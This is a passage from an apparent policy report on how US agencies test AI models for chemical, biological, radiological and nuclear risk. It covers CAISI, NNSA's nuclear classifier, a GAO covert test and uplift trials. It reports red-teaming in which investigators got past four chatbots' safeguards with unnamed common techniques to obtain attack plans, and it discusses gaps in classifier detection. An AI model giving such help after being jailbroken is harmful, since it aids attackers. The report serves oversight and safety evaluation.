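| Chemical and biological, unclassified | Commerce, through the AI Safety Institute | CAISI, under voluntary agreements with developers |
| Chemical and biological, classified | Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce to plan it together | No public assignment; CAISI's agreements allow for classified testing |
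| Nuclear and radiological | Energy, through NNSA | No public assignment, but secrecy law still favors Energy |
| Hacking, classified | NSA | NSA, under the June 2026 order |

### From question sets to uplift

Evaluators usually begin with a fixed set of questions because a computer can quickly give a new model the whole set and compare its score with those of older models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example, DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISI and released in October 2026. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with.

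DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same process could produce a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tried the test on about 30 leading models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly.

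The models often rated a question's danger differently from the experts, and they usually answered even when they identified a possible misuse. Refusals did not become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, contrary to the researchers' expectation. This suggests that developers haven't taught their models to weigh risk against benefit.

The accuracy scores are harder to use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get. A score alone can't measure that, because it doesn't capture what a person can do with the model's knowledge. A model that got each step of a ten-step procedure right 67% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole procedure right less than 2% of the time. Users would probably fail without knowing why unless they could spot mistakes and ask again, which would greatly improve their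 chances.

Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions are good.

In red-teaming, an expert talks with the model at length, asks follow-up questions and describes to it problems like those that come up in a laboratory. This can show whether the model notices its own errors or can work out why an experiment failed, which a list of separate questions mostly can't. The results depend heavily on who the experts are and how long they have, so another team might reach a different conclusion. Experts can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a virologist, unlike a novice, may fill in a missing step without noticing or recognize the one good suggestion among five bad ones.

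Evaluators also have to distinguish a model's abilities from the effects of its safeguards, because a chatbot that refuses a question may or may not be able to answer it. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testing these versions shows the model's underlying ability, while testing the public version shows how well the safeguards work.

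Passing a test doesn't prove that a safeguard works. If evaluators try 300 times to get a dangerous answer and never succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. The evaluators may also be less patient or inventive than the people who will try later. A single dangerous answer is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the safeguard can fail.

The last step is to measure uplift, which is how much the model helps people beyond what is already public. A model that gets 67% on a chemistry test provides little uplift if students with a search engine get 65%, and a great deal if they get 20%. The best evidence comes from controlled trials, in which some participants have the model and others don't, but these take much longer than running a question set.

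Comparing a new model with the sources already available can understate the risk, because those sources now include older AI models. Each new model may add only a little to the one before, and so pass the test, while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. To measure the whole change, an evaluator has to keep a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with a search engine and textbooks before ChatGPT.

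### Commerce's testing center

CAISI has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The institute's testing was voluntary, so it had never been able to limit anyone. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

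Lutnick kept the center's job of testing AI models for risks and added a second, helping American AI companies succeed. In announcing the change, his department told the center to concentrate on demonstrable risks, including biological and chemical weapons, and made it the industry's main contact in the government. The two jobs can conflict, since a bad test result for an American model is also bad for the company that made it.

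CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated their agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST doesn't say how many of these covered CBRN weapons.

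CAISI is too small to employ a specialist in every kind of weapon, so it borrows experts on subjects such as pathogens and warheads from other agencies. In November 2024, it set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), with members from the Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Health departments, among others. Evaluators from these agencies can take part in CAISI's tests and comment on its work, but their agencies can call them back.

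CAISI has published few results, and they contain little about weapons. The most relevant came out in November 2024, when the institute and its British counterpart reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its safeguards, its hacking and programming skills, and its ability to help with biological research. With the right software tools, the model matched or outperformed human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Because the questions came from ordinary biology, the result showed that the model could help a scientist but did not show that it could help make a weapon.

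The evaluations of Chinese models have been less useful for judging CBRN risks. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It measured their cost, their security, their tendency to repeat Chinese government positions, and their performance in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. DeepSeek's models complied with malicious requests much more often than the American ones when testers used a common method of getting past the safeguards. But CAISI didn't measure how much the models could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. A later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also concentrated on general skills, hacking and censorship.

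This gap matters because the Chinese companies release the best open-weight models. Even a single published sentence from CAISI on how capable these models are with chemical and biological weapons would be useful.

### The center in late 2026

In a letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). By November the center had stopped publishing them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. It still issues guidance. In October it published voluntary practices, written with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, for developers whose AI agents break the rules during training or testing. Some of the center's work also still reaches the public through a partner, Scale, which announced the DualChem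 results that month.

The center has no permanent director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to a July report (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST now also runs the center. The Associated Press puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and reports that other staff have also left.

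CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, says the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center under the president's science and cyber advisers. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry, while other observers think the connection could bring the center more influence and money.

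Both outcomes are possible, but the fear is harder to dismiss now that the findings are secret. If the center still published them, outside scientists could at least notice when a conclusion didn't follow from the test.

CAISI can't demand a model from a developer or block its release. Trump's June order also states that its section on testing doesn't authorize a mandatory license or approval for new models. A developer that joins the order's voluntary framework can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The White House finished the framework in August but hadn't published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework tests hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), so even full participation wouldn't guarantee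 a test for weapons knowledge.

The Commerce Department can issue binding orders on exports, but CAISI has no similar power. In June 2026, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of two models because he feared that foreign governments would use them for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

### Why nuclear answers need cleared judges

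Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, or on the production of enriched uranium and plutonium, are "restricted data" from the moment they exist, unless the government has declassified them. Most other government secrets become secret only when an official decides that releasing them would damage national security. Lawyers call such nuclear information "born secret" because the rule applies no matter who worked it out, even if that person has never seen a secret document.

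In 1979 the government used this rule to persuade a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although the writer said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the courts never finally decided whether the rule violates freedom of the press.

A model trained only on public text might combine scattered facts into a correct design detail that the government has never released. How secrecy law applies to machine-generated text is unsettled. Testing is also difficult because an engineer without a security clearance can't look up the right answer, and a government scientist who knows it can't tell the engineer whether the model got it right, since confirming a correct answer would reveal restricted data. Cleared staff therefore have to judge the answers on computers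 approved for secret material.

Chemistry and biology have no equivalent law. Much of the relevant knowledge is in scientific journals, so university scientists and companies such as Scale can write questions and mark the answers. Secret information, such as which methods a terrorist group has tried, still matters, but a useful test doesn't have to start with it. Biden could therefore give Commerce the unclassified chemical and biological tests while leaving nuclear tests to Energy.

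The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* describes NNSA as leading safety tests of the most advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk, including red-teaming. Biden had required NNSA to build systems for classified and unclassified tests, with automated question sets and a way for human experts to question a model directly. NNSA also needed a secure and legal way to bring in companies' private models. Once it had a model, it would have 30 days to complete a first evaluation.

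Biden also instructed NNSA to test models both unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which means extra training on selected data. This was a good instruction because a foreign weapons laboratory would also fine-tune a model. A model that contains little information about warheads today might improve quickly when trained on the laboratory's own files. Testing only the unmodified model would miss that improvement, so testing after fine-tuning comes closer to measuring what a skilled state program could gain.

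The Energy Department had to report its findings to the president at least once a year, say whether anything needed correcting, and judge whether its own methods were good enough. The reports were not for publication, and the restricted data rule would have kept most of the details secret anyway. The memorandum that required them is no longer in force.

### NNSA, Anthropic and the nuclear classifier

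The best-documented nuclear testing involves Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It began working with NNSA in April 2024, six months before Biden's memorandum. The company put a version of Claude on a top-secret computer system, where NNSA's specialists could red-team it without exposing restricted data. Their findings remain secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude gave any worrying answers.

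The work led to a nuclear classifier, a safeguard that Anthropic announced in August 2025 and said it had built with NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories. The classifier is an AI system that tries to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors or a patient's questions about radiation treatment.

NNSA had to share what it had learned without revealing secrets, so it drew up a list of warning signs that Anthropic's uncleared staff could see. Anthropic then generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless, to test the classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

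These results are good for a first version, but the classifier missed about one worrying prompt in 19. Someone who kept asking would probably trigger it eventually. But if the misses had something in common, such as unusual phrasing, the same person could get through repeatedly.

The absence of false positives in a test also doesn't rule them out in real use. If the classifier flags none of 200 harmless prompts, its true false positive rate could still be around 1.5%, which would mean up to 15,000 false alarms in a million harmless nuclear conversations. Artificial prompts are also tidier than what real people type. Anthropic found some false alarms once the classifier was in use. Fighting in the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations about the news. A second system, which summarizes groups of conversations, then identified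 them as harmless.

The classifier may add little safety, because the people it is most likely to catch are among those least likely to succeed in building a nuclear weapon. A lone attacker would still need enriched uranium or plutonium, and a state weapons program can run its own model.

The method may prove more useful than this particular classifier, because it lets an agency use secret knowledge to help a company without revealing that knowledge. The same approach could work for biological weapons, where attackers depend less on rare material and a chatbot's advice could matter more. Callahan had asked for similar guidance at Homeland Security in 2024.

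### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Department of Defense labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Anthropic sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and the company asked for a rehearing.

It's unclear whether the dispute has interrupted the nuclear work. NNSA belongs to the Energy Department, so a Pentagon designation doesn't automatically end that work. But the June memorandum applies beyond the Pentagon. Under it, the heads of national security agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off or alter an AI system the military depends on.

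The White House lets agencies grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements." NNSA could therefore keep testing Claude even if the government stopped buying it. This would be sensible, because a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic doesn't make Claude less useful to a proliferator.

The classifier runs on Anthropic's own systems, so it would keep running if the company and NNSA stopped working together, but it would start to become outdated. The published figures date from 2025, and Anthropic has since released much more capable models. Without NNSA, the company would have nobody to tell it whether the list of warning signs still covers what the newer models can do.

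### Access, secrecy and open weights

Voluntary testing works best with companies that are already careful. A developer with a dangerous model and little interest in safety can decline to take part, or let CAISI test the model and then ignore the result. Companies still have reasons to cooperate, because government specialists know things their own staff don't and an early warning could prevent a scandal. A law could require access, but Congress would have to give the testers enough staff and computers to use that access. With $10 million a year, CAISI would struggle to examine every major release promptly, because a single company may release several models in two months.

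The government has also encouraged companies to check themselves. The heads of the leading companies signed a one-page accord at the White House in the fall of 2026, promising "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Speaking to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role is left for government testing if companies evaluate their own models and hire outside evaluators.

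The case for government testing is clearest for nuclear weapons, because a private auditor can't lawfully judge whether a model has revealed restricted data unless the government clears its staff and gives them the relevant facts. The case is weaker for unclassified chemistry and biology, where private laboratories can write tests as well as CAISI can. Even there, an auditor who depends on a company for access and fees has more reason to be lenient than a government evaluator does.

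Secrecy is partly justified, since a list of the questions that a model answered correctly would help an attacker. But the agencies could withhold that list and still usefully report which models they had tested for which kinds of weapon, whether the safeguards held, and whether the model gave more help than public sources did. Congress currently can't easily tell whether a model's test results were reassuring or the model was never tested.

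The government can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, since anyone can download them, and its specialists can fine-tune them as a weapon-maker might. But by the time a model can be downloaded, it is too late to stop the release. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models about eight months after the release of R1, the oldest of them. If it had found that R1 could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, it could have warned chemical suppliers and the police, but it couldn't have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

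Testing a model before release would give the government a chance to persuade the developer to wait, but none of the agreements CAISI has announced is with a Chinese company. An open-weight model that offers serious help with a weapon would reduce the value of other developers' safeguards, because an attacker could use it even if Claude refused every dangerous question.

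## GAO's 2026 chatbot test and the controlled trials

CAISI and NNSA usually test AI models with the developer's cooperation. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested four public chatbots without telling the companies, and all four helped its investigators plan an attack. Neither of GAO's scenarios involved a CBRN weapon, and GAO didn't check how far the investigators would have got with an ordinary search engine. Other researchers have made that comparison in controlled trials, mostly for biology.

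### The covert test

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI in ways that threaten national security and the economy. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). GAO published the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), on November 18, 2026.

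GAO used survey and web traffic data to pick four popular American platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators randomly assigned two to a scenario in which an explosive device causes mass casualties, and the other two to a scenario in which an attack on the electrical grid is meant to cause economic harm (MeriTalk, 2026). They tested each platform once.

All four platforms' safeguards reacted at some point, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques and had usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure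 or a fault, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

To check the plans, GAO did its own research, visited sites and interviewed experts. One was the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. GAO changed some of its checks for safety reasons and didn't test every instruction. It concluded that the plans were "largely viable".

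The plans contained mistakes. One gave the wrong date for the event it was meant to coincide with. A map showed roads in the wrong place, and another plan overlooked high walls around a target. These mistakes offer little protection, because an attacker who visited the site would notice most of them. Technical errors in the instructions would be a bigger obstacle, but outsiders can't tell how many there were because GAO withheld the prompts, the techniques and the results for each named platform. Withholding them was right for safety, but it means readers have to trust GAO's experts.

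### What it implies for weapons of mass destruction

The explosives scenario counts as a WMD attack under the federal criminal statute, which covers ordinary bombs, but not under the Pentagon's definition. For an agency worried about CBRN weapons, the test is mainly evidence about chatbots' safeguards. Someone who knows the common ways around those safeguards has a fair chance of getting harmful help from a popular chatbot.

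It's less clear whether the same person would succeed with a question about pathogens or nerve agents. Developers have added protections for some weapons-related subjects, such as Anthropic's nuclear classifier. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help untrained people develop biological weapons. GAO didn't test any of these protections.

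A written plan is also less useful for some weapons than for others. GAO's experts could judge the explosives instructions fairly confidently without building anything. A plan for making a virus leaves much more room for failure, because living cells have to survive and each step has to work before the next can start. But some parts of the plans in GAO's test, such as the choice of a target and advice on avoiding the police, would be useful with any weapon.

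The few known cases of real misuse mostly involve familiar weapons. According to ABC News, authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, and Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles using its model. These cases fit the view of experts interviewed by Bajema and Zarka that attackers prefer methods they know, but there are too few to say much about how often anyone would try to get a biological or chemical weapon.

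### The companies' objections

Anthropic's criticism was the most important: GAO couldn't measure uplift because it had no comparison group of people who tried to make the same plans without a chatbot. GAO agreed that such a comparison would have value, but replied that its review did not set out to measure how much time a chatbot saves.

That is a reasonable answer to Hassan's question about how people could misuse these products. But GAO's public summary says the platforms turned existing information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months", and GAO had no comparison group to support this claim about speed. The claim may well be true, but it is also the part of the summary that readers are most likely to take as proof of uplift.

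GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't be used to rank the platforms. All four attempts succeeded, but that would happen about one time in 16 even if only half of such attempts succeeded overall. GAO also didn't test any platform on both scenarios, so a ranking couldn't separate differences between platforms from differences between scenarios.

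OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from. The investigators had combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience, so a novice might not have produced plans as good from the same conversations. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and said ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

OpenAI also ran the requests behind 325 of the responses through a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the company found three original responses that fell short of its policies and said the newer model refused the prompts behind them. Replaying old prompts is an easy test, because a live investigator would reword a refused request and try again.

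Walsh described a similar discussion with one company about more than 300 prompts. The company's representatives told GAO that a third of the answers were harmless, a third were refusals and a third steered the user toward something safer. Walsh wasn't persuaded, because the investigators had still got what they wanted.

Google said that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that it varies its moderation and that the paid American accounts GAO used carry less risk than free or foreign ones. If that means paying Americans get lighter moderation, it is hard to reconcile with ODNI's view that the most likely terrorist attacker in the United States is a lone person already in the country. Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes the company asking for more detail so that it could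 reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards.

GAO made no recommendations because it was reviewing private products, not a federal program. Hassan will chair the Senate homeland security committee from January 2027 and has promised an early hearing on AI risks. She is considering a requirement for more rigorous safety testing.

### How researchers measure uplift

An uplift trial needs two groups of similar people with the same task and the same amount of time. Both groups can search the internet, and one group also has an AI model. Experts then score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' scores.

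The researchers should randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI model. If participants could choose, the more motivated or technically skilled ones might pick the model, and their success would make it look more useful than it is. The researchers also have to keep the other group from using AI, which has become harder now that search engines display AI-written answers. They should decide in advance which result matters most, so that they can't pick whichever one looks striking afterwards.

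The comparison group determines what a trial can show. For example, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus. Reflection, an AI company, compared its Beam model with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. This comparison can help show whether releasing Beam would add to what people can already get, but not how much either model helps beyond a search engine. Reflection acknowledges that the results weren't statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

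### Trials with written plans and computer tasks

RAND, a research organization that often works for the government, published the best-known early trial in 2024. It assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with the internet only and some with an AI model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. With so few teams, RAND could have detected only a very large effect. It also used models from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

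Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger trial of written plans that covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon. They recruited 527 people with limited scientific training. One group planned an attack with only a search engine, a second planned with an unreleased AI model, and a third planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. Specialists in the science and in terrorist operations scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

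Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, equaled at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people started a plan with the model and when they revised one. Only the results for radiological weapons met all three criteria. Uplift was smallest for biological weapons, which is surprising given how much of the public debate concerns them.

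The model could fail the test and still give some help. In chemistry, for instance, it improved the practical side of plans that people had already written, but not the science. The nuclear result is narrower than it sounds, because that scenario was about acquiring and smuggling nuclear material, not building a bomb. Amazon then trained the model to address the radiological problem and updated its content filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Amazon was evaluating its own model, but it published a result that reflected badly on the company.

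The largest gains come from a trial of computer-based biology, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The team, mainly from Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, gave 57 novices difficult questions and programming tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

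That figure is a ratio of odds, not of percentages. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so people with a model got about three and a half times as many answers right, but they still got more than four out of five wrong.

On a test of practical virology, the novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those without it and 22.2% for expert virologists. The comparison with experts is rough because they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, which suggests that the novices ignored good advice or asked the wrong questions. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

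The models gave an advantage on every task set except a long virology exercise, on which the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the paper that the exercise was based on, and they think this removed much of the benefit of a model. If they are right, a good part of a chatbot's value to a novice is in finding and interpreting the right source. Some model refusals and a mistake in the instructions also affected the scores.

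### The laboratory trial

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's researchers for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. Nobody knew whether a novice could turn that knowledge into working experiments. Earlier hands-on trials had been short or had involved ten people or fewer.

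Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. They worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus they made was a harmless one that researchers use for gene therapy.

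Half of the participants had only the internet. The other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced each one.

The models made no clear difference to how many people finished all three core tasks, which was the main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

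The success rate was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet group, a difference of 1.4 percentage points. People with AI therefore succeeded about four-fifths as often, a ratio of 0.79. Only nine people succeeded across both groups, which is too few to show that AI made novices worse at biology. If one more person in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 0.99, and with two more it would have been 1.18.

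A confidence interval measures this kind of uncertainty. The method for calculating a 95% interval would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 such trials. Here the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet-only success rate. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, then anywhere from about 1.6% to 17% might succeed with a model. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the result isn't statistically significant. It also includes 2, so the data are compatible with a model that doubles a novice's chances.

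The trial is therefore decent evidence that mid-2025 models didn't triple a novice's chance of finishing the core tasks, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only 36% of the time.

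Smaller steps toward the goal gave more information because more people completed them. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also reached that point about six days sooner, and it had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it suggests a modest benefit.

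### Bad advice or clumsy hands

The result was probably weak because the novices lacked tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, likely because a video can show what a technique looks like.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations and notebooks. It suggests that poor lab skills explain fewer of the failures than they first seemed to on one of the hardest tasks, assembling pieces of DNA. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them produced the right result. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on part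 could have been as high as 41%.

The models had often given wrong advice about the choice, which involved no lab work. Joe Torres, a senior researcher on the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models often quickly gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

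The 41% figure may overstate the novices' ability, since the 29 people who got the right answer from a model may also have been better in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the newer models' advice but did not give it to new novices. Their work is still a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as a lasting limit.

Other SecureBio scientists go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic lab skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. Active Site's figures partly support this, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. But only about one in 15 of that group finished the core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and the materials supplied. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials without attracting attention,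 but might have longer than the trial's eight weeks.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | People and models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams; models from 2023 | Written plans for a biological attack | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices; models from 2025 | Biology questions and programming | Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices; models from mid-2025 | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
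| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts; one unreleased model | Written plans for four kinds of weapon | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |

The type of task explains much of the difference. Zhang's and Hong's teams used models from about the same period but found very different effects, one in on-screen tasks and the other in laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws the same distinction and calls the evidence on uplift mixed. A novice can copy a correct answer into a written test without understanding it, but in a lab they have to notice when the answer is wrong, and a mistake can set the work back by days.

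Written plans fall somewhere in between. They require more judgement than a quiz, but their scores depend on experts' predictions, which nobody can ethically test. Specialists estimated that even the plans Gupta's participants made with AI would mostly fail, with an average chance of delivering the weapon of 23% for radiological plans and 7% for biological ones.

All three of the 2026 trials recruited people with little training, because the usual fear is that AI will turn amateurs into attackers. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists may get more out of a model, since they can spot errors and ask better follow-up questions. If so, trials with novices could miss the people whom AI helps most. There are far fewer trained scientists than novices, but each one starts much closer to being able to build a working weapon.

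### What an agency can infer

The trials measure only one part of the risk, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The organizers gave every participant a task, so the results can't show whether a chatbot would persuade more people to try. None of the trials could detect the effect in the hypothetical example at the start, in which AI raises the number of chemical attacks without making anyone more skilled.

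Trials are most useful for ruling out large effects. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a companion project in which forecasters estimated that if a future version of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Active Site's interval excludes a fivefold effect for the models of mid-2025, so an official could reasonably have concluded that those models were not an emergency. The forecasters' outbreak estimate is only a rough guide, because they had also predicted that 27% of novices would succeed with AI and 12% without, much higher than the actual rates.

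Averages can also hide large effects on the few people who matter most. If AI makes no difference to 99 novices but turns the hundredth into a competent virologist, a trial with 77 people in the AI group may not include that person, and even if it did, the average would barely change. The trial could miss AI's effect on a criminal who keeps trying for two years in the same way.

Companies have sometimes acted on much weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials had as few as 8 to 10 participants. In Anthropic's own trials, novices did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon when they used its models. This result contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025. That was sensible, because extra filters do little harm compared with a pandemic and the company could relax them later. A permanent ban on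 a type of model would need better evidence.

An agency also shouldn't assume that a result for one kind of weapon applies to another. Amazon would have missed the radiological problem if it had tested only biology. Terrorists have used chemical weapons, yet these have received the least attention relative to their importance. A laboratory trial with harmless chemicals, modeled on Active Site's, would help fill that gap.

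The hardest problem is that developers replace models faster than researchers can test them and explain the results. Active Site finished its lab work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By the time Rodriguez and colleagues explained them that November, developers had replaced all the models involved. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. A government agency could repeat the trial every year with new models and keep the internet-only group as a fixed baseline.

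By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 13.2%. Measuring progress through the intermediate steps would reduce that number, because many more novices complete the early steps.

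## Export controls on AI and biotechnology

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can stop a company from supplying a dangerous product to a foreign customer, which neither CAISI nor GAO can do. The bureau keeps a list of dual-use goods, software and technology, and a company needs a license to export a listed item to certain countries. Officials decide whether to grant a license based on the item, its recipient and its intended use.

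If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States, the law treats that as an export to the employee's country. Governments also coordinate their lists of controlled goods and technology, because a buyer refused in one country may try another. They do this through the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, and through the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use technology.

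### The 2018 law

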